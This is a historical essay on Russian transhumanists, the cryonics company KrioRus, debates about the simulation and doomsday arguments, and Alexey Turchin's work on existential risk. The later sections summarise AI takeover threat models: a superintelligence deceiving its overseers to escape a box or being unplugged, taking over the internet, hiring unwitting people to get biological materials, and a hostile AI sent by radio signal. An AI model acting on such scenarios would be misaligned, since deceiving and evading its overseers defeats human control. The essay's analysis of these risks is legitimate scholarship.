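# Russian transhumanists and early Russian-language writing on existential risk, 2003 to 2012

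## The Russian Transhumanist Movement, 2002 to 2008

The Russian Transhumanist Movement (RTM) is a Moscow organisation that four people set up in 2003 or 2004 to spread transhumanism in Russia. Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to overcome biological constraints such as ageing, death and limited intelligence. The movement's best-known offshoot is KrioRus, a cryonics company that stores the bodies or heads of the dead at very low temperature in the hope that later technology will revive them. Through a later member, Alexey Turchin, the movement also helped bring Western writing on human extinction into Russian.

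*Simulation Typology and Termination Risks* (Turchin, Batin and colleagues, 2019) defines existential risks as those that could cause human extinction or permanently reduce humanity's potential. Writing on the subject also uses the broader term global catastrophic risk, which covers any serious harm on a world scale, whether or not humanity could recover. A war that killed a billion people but left the rest able to rebuild would be a global catastrophe but not an existential one.

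Much of the early work on existential risks came from a small English-speaking circle. Nick Bostrom, a Swedish-born philosopher, founded the World Transhumanist Association (WTA, later renamed Humanity+) with David Pearce in 1998 and published a classification of these risks in 2002. According to his *Curriculum Vitae*, he directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford from 2005. Eliezer Yudkowsky started the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI) in 2000. It studied how to build a machine that would be more intelligent than any person but still have goals that were good for people.

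### Cosmism and the imported word

Russia had its own philosophers of immortality long before this. Nikolai Fedorov, a librarian in nineteenth-century Moscow, taught that humanity should unite in a "common cause" of abolishing death, resurrecting everyone who had ever lived, and settling other planets to make room for them. His philosophy is called cosmism. The Nation's *The Strange and Often Radical Pursuit of Immortality in Russia*, a review of a book by the anthropologist Anya Bernstein, describes its later history. The Soviet state banned Fedorov's writings, but dissidents took them up again in the 1960s and 1970s. Anastasia Gacheva, whose mother Svetlana Semenova was one of those dissidents, now runs a Fedorov Society in Moscow.

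It is not clear that the RTM grew out of cosmism, though some Russian scholars have claimed priority for cosmism over transhumanism in general. Тихонова (2021), in *Трансгуманизм, наука и лженаука* ("Transhumanism, Science and Pseudoscience"), thinks Russian critics call transhumanism unoriginal partly because of a language barrier, since transhumanist writing is mostly in English and these critics mostly know the manifestos. Красников (2022), in a student article, *Философия русского космизма как теоретическая основа современного социально-политического движения трансгуманистов*, found that cosmists and transhumanists both want immortality and want people to steer their own evolution, but that cosmists aim at a fixed ideal world while transhumanists expect improvement without an end state. He also found that the best-known transhumanist texts and programmes do not name cosmism as a forerunner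 and that a direct link is very hard to trace, though he counts the later, scientific branch of cosmism among the influences on transhumanism.

Those findings concern transhumanism worldwide. For the Moscow group, the order of events is better evidence, and it suggests that transhumanism was imported from abroad. The group's founding texts were translations from English. When Danila Medvedev, its first translator, began work, a search for the word "transhumanism" in Russian gave three results, all irrelevant, according to *Dr. Danila Medvedev*, a promotional profile on the site of the Lifeboat Foundation, an American nonprofit.

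The cosmists were close to the transhumanists, and some were their friends. KrioRus offered Semenova free cryonic storage when she was dying, but Gacheva declined on her behalf because Semenova held that immortality had no meaning unless it included everyone. Bernstein still sees something distinctively Russian in KrioRus, because it began as a kind of cooperative and its care for dead relatives resembles the duty to one's parents that Fedorov preached. The reviewer in The Nation finds this argument weak, because American cryonicists have also put much of their effort into preserving relatives, especially parents.

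### From translation to organisation

Medvedev received a doctorate in finance in St Petersburg in 2002 and worked as an investment analyst. That same year he translated the Transhumanist FAQ, the WTA's question-and-answer introduction, written mainly by Bostrom, and posted it online. The first Russian translation of *The Prospect of Immortality* followed in 2003, according to the Lifeboat Foundation. The American Robert Ettinger had launched cryonics with the book in the 1960s.

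Ettinger proposed that people freeze their dead instead of burying them, so that future medicine would have something to repair. In Тихонова's summary, he also argued that everyone's chance of revival would depend on the good faith of everyone else, so fear of losing the bodies would restrain unrest. Elites, he argued, would have to share the technology because the masses would revolt against anyone who withheld it. Тихонова notes that revival after freezing remains entirely hypothetical more than half a century later.

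Three others organised the movement with Medvedev. Valeria Pride is the pen name of Valeria Udalova. According to the Lifeboat Foundation's *Valerija Udalova (Pride)*, she graduated in physics in Moscow in 1984 and wrote many popular science articles. Igor Artyukhov, a biophysicist, later became the scientific director of KrioRus. Igor Kirilyuk translated Pearce's works and cared most about "paradise engineering", Pearce's programme for abolishing suffering by biotechnology. These people became involved because of their concern about death and suffering, and nothing in the accounts of their interests at the time suggests that AI was a reason.

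Sources disagree about when the group became an organisation. Черемных and Губанов (2024) give 2003 in *Трансгуманизм как общественное движение* ("Transhumanism as a Social Movement"). They write that the group formed on the basis of the Russian Philosophical Society and began its educational work with the website Bessmertie.ru ("immortality"). Medvedev's profile gives 2004. One participant's later recollection also points to around 2003, so the evidence slightly favours that year, but the journal article came two decades after the events and Medvedev was there. Both dates would fit if a loose circle formed in 2003 and became a formal organisation in 2004. None of these accounts cites a founding document.

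Sources disagree about when KrioRus was founded. The Lifeboat Foundation gives 2003 in its profile of Pride and May 2005 in its profile of Medvedev, while The Nation gives 2006. The best-supported date is 2005, because it is the only one given with a month and because KrioRus took its first client, Lydia Fedorenko, that year. The company had no storage facility yet, so her relatives had to store her brain in dry ice. The other dates probably come from other events around that time. In 2003 Artyukhov was chief adviser to a project to preserve the brain of a dead biotechnologist, and in 2006 KrioRus built its first storage facility, outside Moscow.

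It had little money and was staffed mostly by volunteers. Its founders mainly wanted to provide free or cheap cryonics for activists' relatives and pets, and Pride froze her mother in 2008. Clients could choose to store the whole body or only the brain. Storing only the brain cost about two thirds less and left the family a body to bury.

### Medvedev against the simulation argument

Medvedev also wrote philosophy. His target in 2003 was Bostrom's simulation argument, which appeared in print that year after drafts had circulated for a couple of years. Bostrom concluded that at least one of three propositions is true:

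1. The human species is very likely to go extinct before it reaches a "posthuman" stage of technology.
2. Posthuman civilisations are extremely unlikely to run many simulations of their own past.
3. We are almost certainly living in such a simulation.

The reasoning is a head count. Let *f* be the fraction of civilisations that reach the posthuman stage, and *N* the average number of ancestor simulations that each of those runs. If a simulation holds about as many people as one real history, the simulated share of all people with experiences like ours is

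*fN* / (*fN* + 1).

Suppose one civilisation in a hundred gets that far and each of those runs ten thousand simulations. Then *fN* is 100, and 100 out of every 101 such people are simulated. Someone who cannot tell which group they belong to should conclude that they are probably in the larger one. This conclusion can be avoided only if *fN* is small, which means that the first or the second proposition is true.

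Medvedev's essay, "Are We Living in Nick Bostrom's Speculation?", disputes both the count of simulated people and the logic of Bostrom's argument. *Interesting and humorous*, a thread on a traders' forum, contains a passage about the count from the Russian version, in machine-like English. In that passage, Medvedev suggests that there may be far fewer unique simulated persons than simulated individuals, and that a large share of them may lack self-awareness and so differ fundamentally from us.

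This is a fair point about what to count. With the figures above, if only one simulated person in a hundred is both unique and conscious, *fN* drops from 100 to 1, and the chance of being simulated drops from 99 per cent to 50 per cent. But if each posthuman civilisation runs ten million simulations instead of ten thousand, the same discount leaves the chance at 99.9 per cent. The objection therefore succeeds only if the discount is enormous, or if there is a reason to think simulated people would hardly ever be conscious.

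Turchin and colleagues discuss such a reason without crediting it to Medvedev. If consciousness takes a lot of computation to simulate and serves no purpose, the simulations that need the least computation would lack it, and these would also be the most numerous. Being conscious would then be evidence of living in the real world. They answer that consciousness may be a side effect of computation, in which case it would need no extra computing power. Nobody knows which is right, so this part of Medvedev's case is unresolved.

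Turchin and colleagues attribute to Medvedev the objection that the logic of Bostrom's simulation argument is circular. Bostrom bases his premises about computing power on the world we observe. If that world is a simulation, we may be unable to infer anything about the world outside from its physics and computers, and we cannot know whether the simulators are our descendants. Accepting the conclusion would then undermine the premises that support it.

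This does not refute the argument. Bostrom (2025), in *The Simulation Argument FAQ*, answers that if we are in a simulation, the third proposition is already true, whatever the outside world is like. If we are not, we can take our evidence about computers at face value, and the head count is valid. Either way, at least one of the three propositions is true.

Part of the objection still holds, though. Turchin and colleagues concede that it casts doubt on any guess about the simulators' computing power or ethics, or about whether they are human descendants, and they argue that alien simulators are more likely. Birch (2012) raised a sharper, related objection in *On the ‘Simulation Argument’ and Selective Scepticism*. He argues that Bostrom trusts our evidence about the physical limits of computation while suspending our evidence about what we are made of, and needs to justify treating the two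 differently. This objection affects how much we should believe the third proposition, which splitting the cases does not settle.

Medvedev got little credit for any of this. Bostrom traces the circularity objection to a 2004 manuscript by F. Besnard, a year after Medvedev's essay. Bostrom lists and annotates the debate on the website *The Simulation Argument*, which has no entry for Medvedev. The Lifeboat Foundation describes the essay as an analysis of "serious mathematical and logical errors". In 2011, Bostrom and Marcin Kulczycki published a fix for a bug in the original argument, but there is no sign that Medvedev had found that bug.

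### The Duma and the academy

Medvedev headed the Russian chapter of the WTA from 2005 to 2010, and the RTM was a collective WTA member. Черемных and Губанов rank the RTM second only to the WTA in number of participants. They put the WTA's membership at more than 6,000 but give no figure for the RTM.

On 21 March 2007 Medvedev and other transhumanists gave a presentation titled "Influence of science on the political situation in Russia ..." in the Duma, the lower house of the Russian parliament. The Liberal Democratic Party of Russia, Vladimir Zhirinovsky's nationalist party, had invited them. The Lifeboat Foundation mentions no result. An invitation from one party was a modest achievement for a movement about three years old, but it does not show that the movement influenced policy.

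The group had more success with academics. In 2008 the journal *Философские науки* ("Philosophical Sciences") published *Феномен NBIC-конвергенции. Реальность и ожидания*, an article by Pride and Danila Medvedev on the merging of nanotechnology, biotechnology, information technology and cognitive science. They begin with the history of technology and write that a single key discovery has usually set its pace for a long period.

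The same year Pride and the scholar Andrey Korotayev edited *Новые технологии и продолжение эволюции человека* (2008) ("New Technologies and the Continuation of Human Evolution"), a 320-page collection. A centre at the Academy of Sciences' Institute for African Studies prepared it. The first part contains papers from a scholarly discussion, and the second contains the discussion itself. An appendix contains translated articles by British scholars and an essay by the philosopher I. M. Shishkin, who places current world-views within Russian "projective" philosophy. His essay is one of the few places where the group's output connects to a Russian tradition.

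A. G. Medvedev, a technology management specialist (not Danila Medvedev), reviewed the book the following year. Медведев (2009), in *Технологические перспективы* ("Technological Prospects"), praised its interdisciplinary approach and the decision to print the debate alongside the papers, and thought the authors' shared transhumanism made the book fresh. The reviewer complained mildly that the papers did not cover every relevant problem and that some of the conclusions were declarations more than arguments, which the reviewer attributed to the format.

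Harsher criticism comes from a weak source, the anonymous and openly mocking wiki entry *Russian Transhumanist Movement*. It describes an organisation that Medvedev and Pride ran by themselves, without elections, and that called itself the "center of world transhumanism" while having perhaps a hundred active participants. According to the entry, the organisation had done nothing of great importance apart from copying Western transhumanists. No reply from Medvedev or Pride is known. The charge about elections appears only in this entry and deserves little weight. The exaggeration is easier to believe, since Medvedev's own profile credits him with the fact that the Patriarch of Moscow knows what transhumanism is. Even this hostile writer grants that the RTM did much to popularise transhumanism in Russia in the 2000s, beginning with the FAQ.

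### How little of it concerned extinction

The group mainly popularised the defeat of death. Черемных and Губанов describe immortality as the centre of its members' attention, and the first website, the Ettinger translation and the cryonics company all support that description. The mission statement they quote also mentions the danger of extinction, as a reason to join. According to the statement, change is so fast, and the uncontrolled development of "supertechnologies" so dangerous, that people must choose between doing nothing, in which case humanity perishes, and building a wonderful future together. The passage names no particular technology and does not explain how humanity might perish.

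The simulation essay came closer to the subject, since extinction is the first of Bostrom's three propositions, but the objections known from it concern counting and knowledge, not the likelihood of extinction. Медведев's four-page review of the 2008 collection lists its themes as the future evolution of humanity, globalisation, the role of intelligence in social evolution, longer lives and their consequences, population and ecology, and transhumanism. Neither human extinction nor danger from AI is on the list. Some contributors may have raised them without the review mentioning it, but Медведев, who had decades of experience in the field, did not think the book was about either.

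## Turchin's translations and contact with Bostrom and the Singularity Institute, 2006 to 2008

Alexey Turchin, a newcomer, made human extinction a subject for the movement. He was born in Moscow in 1973, studied physics and art history at Moscow State University, and became active in the RTM in 2007, according to the Mormon Transhumanist Association's *Alexei Turchin*. He published a novel, *Walk in the Forest*, about an attempt to create a world without suffering, a goal that also interested Kirilyuk.

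Turchin translated texts into Russian, as Medvedev had a few years earlier. The fullest list of his translations is in the Lifeboat Foundation profile *Alexei Valerievich Turchin*, which credits him with every Russian translation on the foundation's site. Bostrom notes Russian versions of three of the texts on his website. A Russian site devoted to the school of Sergey Kurdyumov, a mathematician who studied self-organisation in complex systems, carries one of them under the heading "Philosophy and synergetics".

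| Text | English original | Where the Russian version appears or has a listing |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, "Existential Risks" | *Journal of Evolution and Technology*, 2002 | Lifeboat Foundation, Bostrom's site, Kurdyumov site |
| Bostrom, "A Primer on the Doomsday Argument" | *Colloquia Manilana*, 1999 | Lifeboat Foundation, Bostrom's site |
| Tegmark and Bostrom, "How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?" | *Nature* (short version), 2005 | Lifeboat Foundation, Bostrom's site |
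| Yudkowsky, chapter on cognitive biases | Draft 2006, book 2008 | Lifeboat Foundation |
| Yudkowsky, chapter on AI | Draft 2006, book 2008 | Lifeboat Foundation |

None of these listings dates the Russian versions. Yudkowsky's drafts are dated 31 August 2006, so those two translations must be later. The Lifeboat profile describes Turchin as still working on his book, *Structure of the Global Catastrophe*, which came out in 2008. Most or all of the translations therefore probably date from late 2006 to 2008.

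### Bostrom's four kinds of disaster

Bostrom, in *Existential Risks*, counts a permanent loss of humanity's potential as an existential disaster along with extinction itself, and sorts these disasters by how much of a "posthuman" future they leave:

- **Bangs** are sudden extinctions, for example through nuclear war or an engineered disease.
- **Crunches** leave humanity alive but unable ever to reach the posthuman stage, for example because it has used up its resources.
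- **Shrieks** let some kind of posthumanity emerge, but only a narrow part of what was possible and desirable, for example because a badly designed superintelligence takes control.
- **Whimpers** are slow declines in which a posthuman civilisation gradually loses everything worth valuing.

This scheme depends on transhumanist values, since a peaceful civilisation that stayed human for ever would count as a crunch. A reader who sees nothing wrong with staying human has no reason to call that a disaster, though the members of the RTM would have seen it as one.

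One of Bostrom's notes connects existential risk to what the Russian transhumanists already cared about. He writes that if a good future has to include many of the people now alive, then the current death rate of 150,000 people a day is already part of a "shriek", one of his categories of existential risk. Most people would reject that premise, but it is close to the reason for founding a cryonics company.

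Turchin's translation of that note, in Bostrom's *УГРОЗЫ CУЩЕСТВОВАНИЮ ЧЕЛОВЕЧЕСТВА*, renders "shriek" as *скрип* ("creak") and calls the daily deaths part of a potentially "global" catastrophe. A shriek is by definition existential, so the Russian wording blurs "global" and "existential". Turchin's own book does the same, with "global catastrophe" in the title and "human extinction" in the subtitle. Elsewhere he kept English words such as "memetic" and "recalibration" in brackets beside the Russian and explained "memetic", presumably because his readers had no settled vocabulary for the subject.

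### The doomsday argument

Two of the other translations deal with observation selection effects, which are biases that arise because only surviving observers can collect the evidence. The subject evidently interested Turchin, since the Lifeboat profile also lists two of his own essays, "Observer Fate" and "Natural Disasters and Anthropic Principle".

Bostrom's primer explains the doomsday argument, which is supposed to show from elementary probability that humanity will probably die out sooner than we think. In the primer's example, one urn contains ten balls, numbered 1 to 10, and another contains a million, numbered 1 to 1,000,000. You choose an urn by tossing a coin, draw a ball, and get number 7. The chance of a 7 was one in ten with the small urn and one in a million with the large one, so you are now 100,000 times more likely to have the small urn than the large one.

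The argument treats people as balls, numbered in order of birth. *Universal Doomsday* (2013) considers two possible futures. Either humanity is short-lived and *N*<sub>S</sub> people ever exist, or it is long-lived and a much larger number, *N*<sub>L</sub>, ever exist. Let *R* be *N*<sub>L</sub>/*N*<sub>S</sub>. If you could equally well have been any of these people, the chance of having your particular early birth rank is 1/*N*<sub>S</sub> in the short future and 1/*N*<sub>L</sub> in the long one. Suppose you gave the short future a probability of *p* before thinking about your birth rank. It should now be

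*pR* / (*pR* + 1 − *p*).

A starting probability of 1 per cent rises to 91 per cent if the long future would contain a thousand times as many people. If humanity might settle other planets, *R* could easily be a billion, and even a starting probability of one in a million would rise to 99.9 per cent.

The step from balls to people is the doubtful one, because nobody drew us from an urn. Suppose we think of ourselves as a random choice from all the observers who might have existed, including those in futures that never happen. The long future then has *R* times as many observers we could have been, which makes it *R* times likelier to begin with. This exactly cancels the *R* in the formula, so *p* does not change. The main dispute is over whether to reason this way.

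The argument also fails if there are many civilisations. Long-lived civilisations have as many early members as short-lived ones, so being early does not tell us which kind we belong to. But finding ourselves early is still some evidence that few civilisations anywhere last long. *Universal Doomsday* finds this version of the argument only mildly pessimistic under many reasonable starting assumptions.

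Bostrom considers the doomsday argument inconclusive, "although not for any trivial reason". Turchin was still working on it years later. In *A Meta-Doomsday Argument*, he counts four main forms of the argument and hundreds of publications on it, thinks most attempted refutations have weak points, and concludes that we should be uncertain whether the argument is valid.

### Can Earth's survival show that catastrophes are rare?

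Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, explain why Earth's survival for about four and a half billion years does not show that planet-destroying events are very rare. Even if only one planet in a million lasted long enough to produce people, everyone would live on one of those planets and look back on a long, safe history.

They were considering the possibility that empty space might be unstable and collapse into a different state, that a microscopic black hole might swallow the planet, or that a "strangelet", a hypothetical lump of unusual matter, might convert the planet into more of the same. Some people feared that particle accelerators could set off such an event, and a group of physicists had written a report on the risk from the accelerator at Brookhaven in New York. Bostrom objected that the report overlooked the selection effect.

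Tegmark and Bostrom got around the bias by using the date of Earth's formation, roughly nine billion years after the Big Bang. Many planets formed much earlier. If something destroyed any given region of space once every billion years on average, the chance that a region lasts *t* billion years would be *e*<sup>−*t*</sup>, so a region would be about 150 times likelier to last four billion years than nine. Nearly all observers would then live on planets that formed early. Earth formed late, which would be unlikely unless such catastrophes were rare. Using estimates of the ages of planets, they concluded with 99.9 per cent confidence that catastrophes from natural causes happen at most once in a billion years. From this they derived an upper limit of one in a trillion per year for the risk that an accelerator experiment would destroy Earth.

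A published reply, *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date*, calls this a "fundamental error". It argues that the bound depends on a hypothesis that is implausible for catastrophes in general and false for most of the mechanisms that Tegmark and Bostrom discuss. If strangelets hit planets one at a time, for example, a planet is in danger only once it forms, and it has to survive for as long as people take to evolve, whether it formed early or late. Late planets are then at no disadvantage, so Earth's formation date is no evidence of how great the danger is. The inference works much better for a collapse of empty space, which would also prevent later planets from forming in the region.

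So the number in this translation is doubtful, but the warning about survivorship is sound. Bostrom returned to it in a 2010 paper with Milan Ćirković and Anders Sandberg on the "anthropic shadow", their name for the selection effect that prevents observers from seeing certain kinds of catastrophe in their own recent past. That paper has also been translated into Russian.

### Yudkowsky on error and on AI

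The remaining two translations were of Yudkowsky's chapters for *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008), which Oxford University Press published in July 2008. *Global Catastrophic Risks* collected work by 25 experts on dangers including natural disasters, war, terrorism and AI. Yudkowsky's drafts were online long before the book came out, and Turchin probably worked from them.

In *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks*, Yudkowsky (2006) starts from the premise that hardly anyone wants to destroy the world, so if it happens it will probably be by mistake. He then applies the psychology of error to how people judge such risks. People judge how common something is by how easily they can remember a case, and nobody remembers an extinction. They find a detailed story more likely than one of its parts, although each added detail can only make it less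 likely. Their estimates stay too close to the first number they heard, and after a disaster they believe they could have seen it coming.

The AI chapter, "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", is the most important of the five for the later history of the subject. Yudkowsky (2006) thinks people underestimate AI because the word "intelligence" makes them think of the gap between Einstein and a clever student rather than the gap between humans and mice. Humans had poor claws and teeth, but they beat lions and wolves by inventing weapons. Persuasion, planning and social skill also come from the brain, so a machine far more intelligent than humans would be good at these as well as at chess and mathematics.

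Such a machine might appear suddenly. A "seed AI" is an AI able to improve its own design, and how much it improves depends on how much each improvement helps with the next. If each improvement leads on average to 0.9 more of the same size, the process ends after about ten improvements. If it leads to 1.1, the process keeps growing until something else stops it. Yudkowsky thought sharp jumps in intelligence were the most likely course, but he admitted that he had no confirmed theory for calculating this.

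Yudkowsky argues that a machine's power does not determine what it will do. He mocks the prediction that a superintelligence will bake cheesecakes the size of cities, because being able to bake them is no reason to want to. He thinks people make the same mistake when they say that a powerful AI would wipe us out, or cure our diseases, without explaining why it would have that goal. Possible minds vary so widely that human motives are a bad guide to what an AI would want. Builders therefore have to choose the machine's goals and make sure it has them. He uses "Friendly AI" to mean both the techniques this would require and an AI built with them.

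A common objection was that an AI able to rewrite its own code could remove any goal its builders had given it. Yudkowsky answers that it would have no motive to, just as he would not knowingly take a pill that made him enjoy murder, because he does not now want people to die. This argument doesn't cover accidental changes, for which he only suggests a direction for research. An AI might check changes to itself much as engineers already use machine-checked proofs to verify computer chips.

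AI builders could also succeed technically but choose the wrong goal. Yudkowsky's example is communism, whose first supporters were idealists who couldn't learn from the Soviet Union's history because it hadn't happened yet.

Yudkowsky's practical conclusion depends on the sudden jump. If one AI can get far ahead of everything else, the first one has to be Friendly, because there is no second attempt. If AIs improve slowly and no single one can cause a catastrophe, it may be enough for most of them to be Friendly. He would prepare for the sudden case because he thinks the work would still be useful in the slow one.

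Turchin used the idea of seed AI in his article *Is SETI Dangerous?*, which the Lifeboat Foundation quotes. SETI is the search for radio signals from alien civilisations. If seed AI is possible, Turchin argued, aliens could send one as a computer program. Their message would begin with a video that taught their language and promised great benefits to anyone who ran the code, and the program would then destroy the civilisation that ran it. On this argument, a seed AI could reach Earth without anyone here knowing how to build one, although someone would still have to choose to run it.

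### How close the contacts were

The translations are Turchin's only documented link to the Singularity Institute in these years. No correspondence, visit or donation is known. *SIAI*, a later examination of the institute's finances, omits known contributions below $5,000, so it would not show a small gift. The institute's website hosts Chinese and Korean translations of the AI chapter, but there is no sign that it hosted Turchin's.

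Whether Turchin had permission for the translations is also uncertain. Yudkowsky (2007) released the AI chapter under a licence that allows free copying of the unaltered text but no derivative works, and the chapter on biases has the same terms. A translation is a derivative work, so Turchin needed separate consent. He may well have had it, but no record of it has turned up.

With the Lifeboat Foundation he had a working relationship. It listed him on its advisory board and made him responsible for its Russian texts.

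The evidence of contact with Bostrom is better but still thin. His website names the translators of some of his papers into Arabic and Azerbaijani, but it does not name Turchin. The Future of Humanity Institute credits Bostrom, its director, with a short text in Turchin's book *Structure of the global catastrophe* (2008), under the title *Parenthetical word* (Bostrom, 2008). The title is probably a mistranslation of *вводное слово*, which in Russian grammar means a parenthetical word such as "of course" but here must mean introductory remarks. The institute has a second entry for the same text, and its publication pages also list the book itself.

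Judging by the entries, Bostrom probably wrote the remarks for the book or at least agreed to their use. The entries do not show whether he had read the Russian text or endorsed what it said, or who approached him. Turchin would not have needed his own introduction to Bostrom, because one of the two series editors was Valeria Pride (listed as "V. Prajd"), and Medvedev headed the Russian chapter of the association that Bostrom had co-founded.

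## Structure of the Global Catastrophe, 2008

Turchin's book came out in 2008 as the second volume of "Диалоги о будущем" ("Dialogues about the Future"), a series that Pride edited with the historian Igor Sledzevsky. Its subtitle in English is *Risks of Human Extinction in the XXI Century*. The book seems to have reached readers mainly over the internet. The Future of Humanity Institute described it as an online book in its entry for Bostrom's introductory remarks, and Turchin linked to a copy on Scribd, a document-sharing site.

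In 2008, Европа ("Europe") published his popular companion to it, *Война и еще 25 сценариев конца света* ("War and 25 More Scenarios of the End of the World"), a 320-page paperback.

### Risks that act on each other

Turchin has since said that in the book he tried to explore the idea that disasters cause, worsen and follow one another, so a list that takes them one at a time misses part of the danger. He still finds the idea crucial.

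Suppose the chance of a world war this century is 10 per cent, the chance of an engineered epidemic in peacetime is 1 per cent, and humanity would survive either one alone. Each would then count as zero on a list of extinction risks. If the two were independent, the chance of both would be 0.1 per cent. But a war would wreck hospitals and give governments a reason to make weapons out of diseases, so suppose it raises the chance of an epidemic to 20 per cent. The chance of both is then 2 per cent. If the combination would kill everyone one time in ten, the risk of extinction is 0.2 per cent, all of it from the two happening together.

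Interactions can also lower the total. A smaller disaster might stop technological growth before anyone has built the means for a larger one.

Turchin later suggested that the survivors of a collapse would live by scavenging instead of farming and manufacturing. Such an economy would keep shrinking, people would learn few useful skills, and warlords would profit from fighting over what was left. He compared it to the former Soviet Union, where selling a factory for scrap could pay better than running it. Firearms would remain, and perhaps the germ that caused the collapse. He also thought dogs would start hunting people if 99 per cent of humanity died and all the dogs survived.

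He once tried to put all the global risks into one causal map, which began with evolution and the build-up of human biases and ended in catastrophe. It had too many heavily connected elements to be easy to read, and he decided that maps with fewer than ten elements suit people better. Studying the connections is also difficult, because a hundred risks make 4,950 pairs, even before considering which risk comes first, and there is hardly any evidence about most of them. Choosing which pairs to study therefore depends on judgement as much as listing the risks does.

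### A hostile AI by radio

Turchin did study one pair, AI and SETI. In *Is SETI dangerous?*, Turchin (2008) writes that he had read and thought about global risks every day for a year before he noticed that the two could combine. He concluded that there may be undiscovered global risks whose parts are already well known.

The essay, which has the book's title and the Scribd link under Turchin's name, also sets out his 2008 views on AI. Most of them come from Yudkowsky's chapter, as he acknowledges. Turchin argues that an AI could deceive us as an adult deceives a child, in answer to the many people who assume they could unplug a dangerous AI or keep it in a sealed box. Once on the internet, it might take control of the whole network within days. It could earn money, order biological materials and hire unwitting people to receive them, and so develop advanced nanotechnology. He cites Yudkowsky's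 estimate that an AI would need only weeks to get its own physical infrastructure.

After that the AI would not need people. Turchin expects that they would fight it and that it would have to disarm them, but he does not assume that it would set out to kill them. He thought humanity might have its own AI in 10 to 30 years, between 2018 and 2038. He does not say how he got these dates or give a probability that AI will cause a catastrophe.

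He added to Yudkowsky's ideas a way for the AI to arrive, but even this had precedents. In a story by the astronomer Fred Hoyle, a signal from space contains the design of a computer that turns out to be hostile. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec described a program from space that promises its owner new opportunities, multiplies, destroys the owner and uses the planet to send out more copies. Richard Carrigan, who had a web page at the American physics laboratory Fermilab, feared that a signal might infect the computers of volunteers processing SETI data. Programmers objected that computers keep data and programs separate, and that aliens could not guess the codes in which our programs are written.

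Turchin, who translated one of Carrigan's articles into Russian, avoided this objection with a fifteen-step scenario in which people run the program on purpose. The sender first attracts attention with a beacon, perhaps a star surrounded by shutters that make it blink every few minutes. A weaker radio source nearby transmits a stream of zeros and ones. A fixed pattern marks the end of each line, as in early television, so the receivers can assemble the stream into pictures. Turchin expects any species that can build a radio to understand flat pictures, because eyes evolved independently seven times on Earth.

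The pictures then show radio components next to their symbols, which teaches the receivers to read circuit diagrams. The sender uses these diagrams to describe a Post machine, a minimal computer with only six commands. It is slow but can in principle run any program that another computer can. Nobody would need to build it, since a modern computer could simulate it at great speed. The sender then transmits the AI as a program for this machine.

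The message also needs bait, which might be a promise of cures and cheap energy, an offer of power over its other recipients, or a warning about an enemy civilisation. But Turchin thinks the number of recipients is more dangerous than the bait. Anyone with a good enough radio telescope can point it at the same spot. If the Americans found the message first and swore that they had not run the program, other countries would suspect them of hiding an advantage.

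The effect of numbers is easy to calculate. If each of *n* groups independently has a probability *q* of running the program, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − (1 − *q*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

If *q* is one in a thousand, the risk is about 1 per cent with ten groups and 99.995 per cent with ten thousand. Real groups would not decide independently, since one convincing warning might stop most of them. Still, the calculation is a good reason for his advice to keep the position of any such source secret. He doubted that secrecy would last, because a rumour that someone had found a signal would start others looking.

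### Would anyone send it?

Turchin argues that a large share of alien signals could be hostile even if hostile civilisations are rare. An "infected" civilisation would spend tens of per cent of its resources on sending more copies of the signal, as organisms do on reproduction. A healthy one might spend about a millionth, roughly what he thinks Earth spends on SETI. With one infected civilisation for every million healthy ones, a signal would be equally likely to come from either kind.

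He rounds in his own favour. If an infected civilisation spends 30 per cent of its resources on transmitting, it sends 300,000 times as much as a healthy one, and the hostile share of signals is 23 per cent instead of half. But Earth spends its money on listening, and if healthy civilisations spend even less than a millionth of their resources on transmitting, the hostile share rises again. The reasoning is sound, but it assumes that at least one infected civilisation exists within range.

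It also assumes that the AI fits into a message. Turchin thinks a seed AI could take up only hundreds of kilobytes, and for comparison he estimates that the part of the human genome responsible for the brain is at most 15 megabytes. The comparison is poor because a genome makes a brain only with the help of a cell and a mother, and the child then needs years of experience. The exact size matters little, though. Carrigan had pointed out that sending gigabytes between stars is easy, and a sender could repeat a long message for centuries.

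Turchin answers three objections that had come up in discussion:

- **Aliens are too varied for anyone to predict their behaviour.** He replies that we can only hear from those who build radios and want to tell everyone something, and these must resemble us in at least some ways.
- **A supercivilisation could simply conquer us.** He replies that this is true only of a nearby one, since over great distances a signal is faster and cheaper than a ship.
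- **The attack would usually fail.** He replies that a swindler does not need to fool everyone, and that a few successes would give the sender outposts in another galaxy.

Turchin does not fully answer the objection he considers most serious. An advanced civilisation could fill the galaxy with self-replicating robots within a few million years, and robots would be more reliable than messages. We see none, so he infers that nobody within our galaxy is making SETI attacks. That leaves senders tens or hundreds of millions of light years away, who might have to modulate the light of a whole galactic nucleus to reach us. Anyone able to do that could probably also build ships that travel at nearly the speed of light. He admits that this greatly lowers the probability of an attack, but he does not put it at zero because we cannot know every possible motive.

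He later changed this part of the argument. IEET's *Is SETI Downloading an AI an X-Risk?* (2010), a notice for one of his talks, gives the premises that AI is possible as an ordinary computer program that improves itself, and that there are civilisations between a thousand and a million light years away, close enough for radio contact but too far for travel. The nearer part of that range is inside our own galaxy, where in 2008 he had ruled out attacks. The abstract of *The Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Possibility of Finding Alien AI* (2018), his journal version, also makes slow interstellar travel a necessary condition.

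This condition is hard to accept. A probe moving at a tenth of the speed of light would cross the Milky Way in about a million years, and the galaxy is thousands of times older than that. The scenario therefore needs aliens who can design a superhuman AI but never manage to send out even slow probes.

The warning about how to handle an alien message has held up better than the argument for expecting one. According to the online magazine Inverse, the astronomers Michael Hippke and John Learned later argued that people could check simple text or pictures by printing them out, but would need a computer to process anything more complicated and could not know beforehand whether it was harmful. They also thought that no one could contain an alien AI after reading such a message.

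Turchin did not want SETI banned, and thought calls for a ban were useless. He suggested that people not build anything from an alien message until humanity had its own AI. This would help only if that AI was safe, so the plan depended on solving the problem Yudkowsky was working on.

One of the first responses came in February 2009 from a reader on proza.ru, the Russian literary site where Turchin had posted the English text. The reader called the English bad and asked why Turchin did not write in the language he knew better. Turchin replied that he had written the text in Russian and translated it, and he asked for help with the editing, but the reader was too busy.

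### Earth's record of survival

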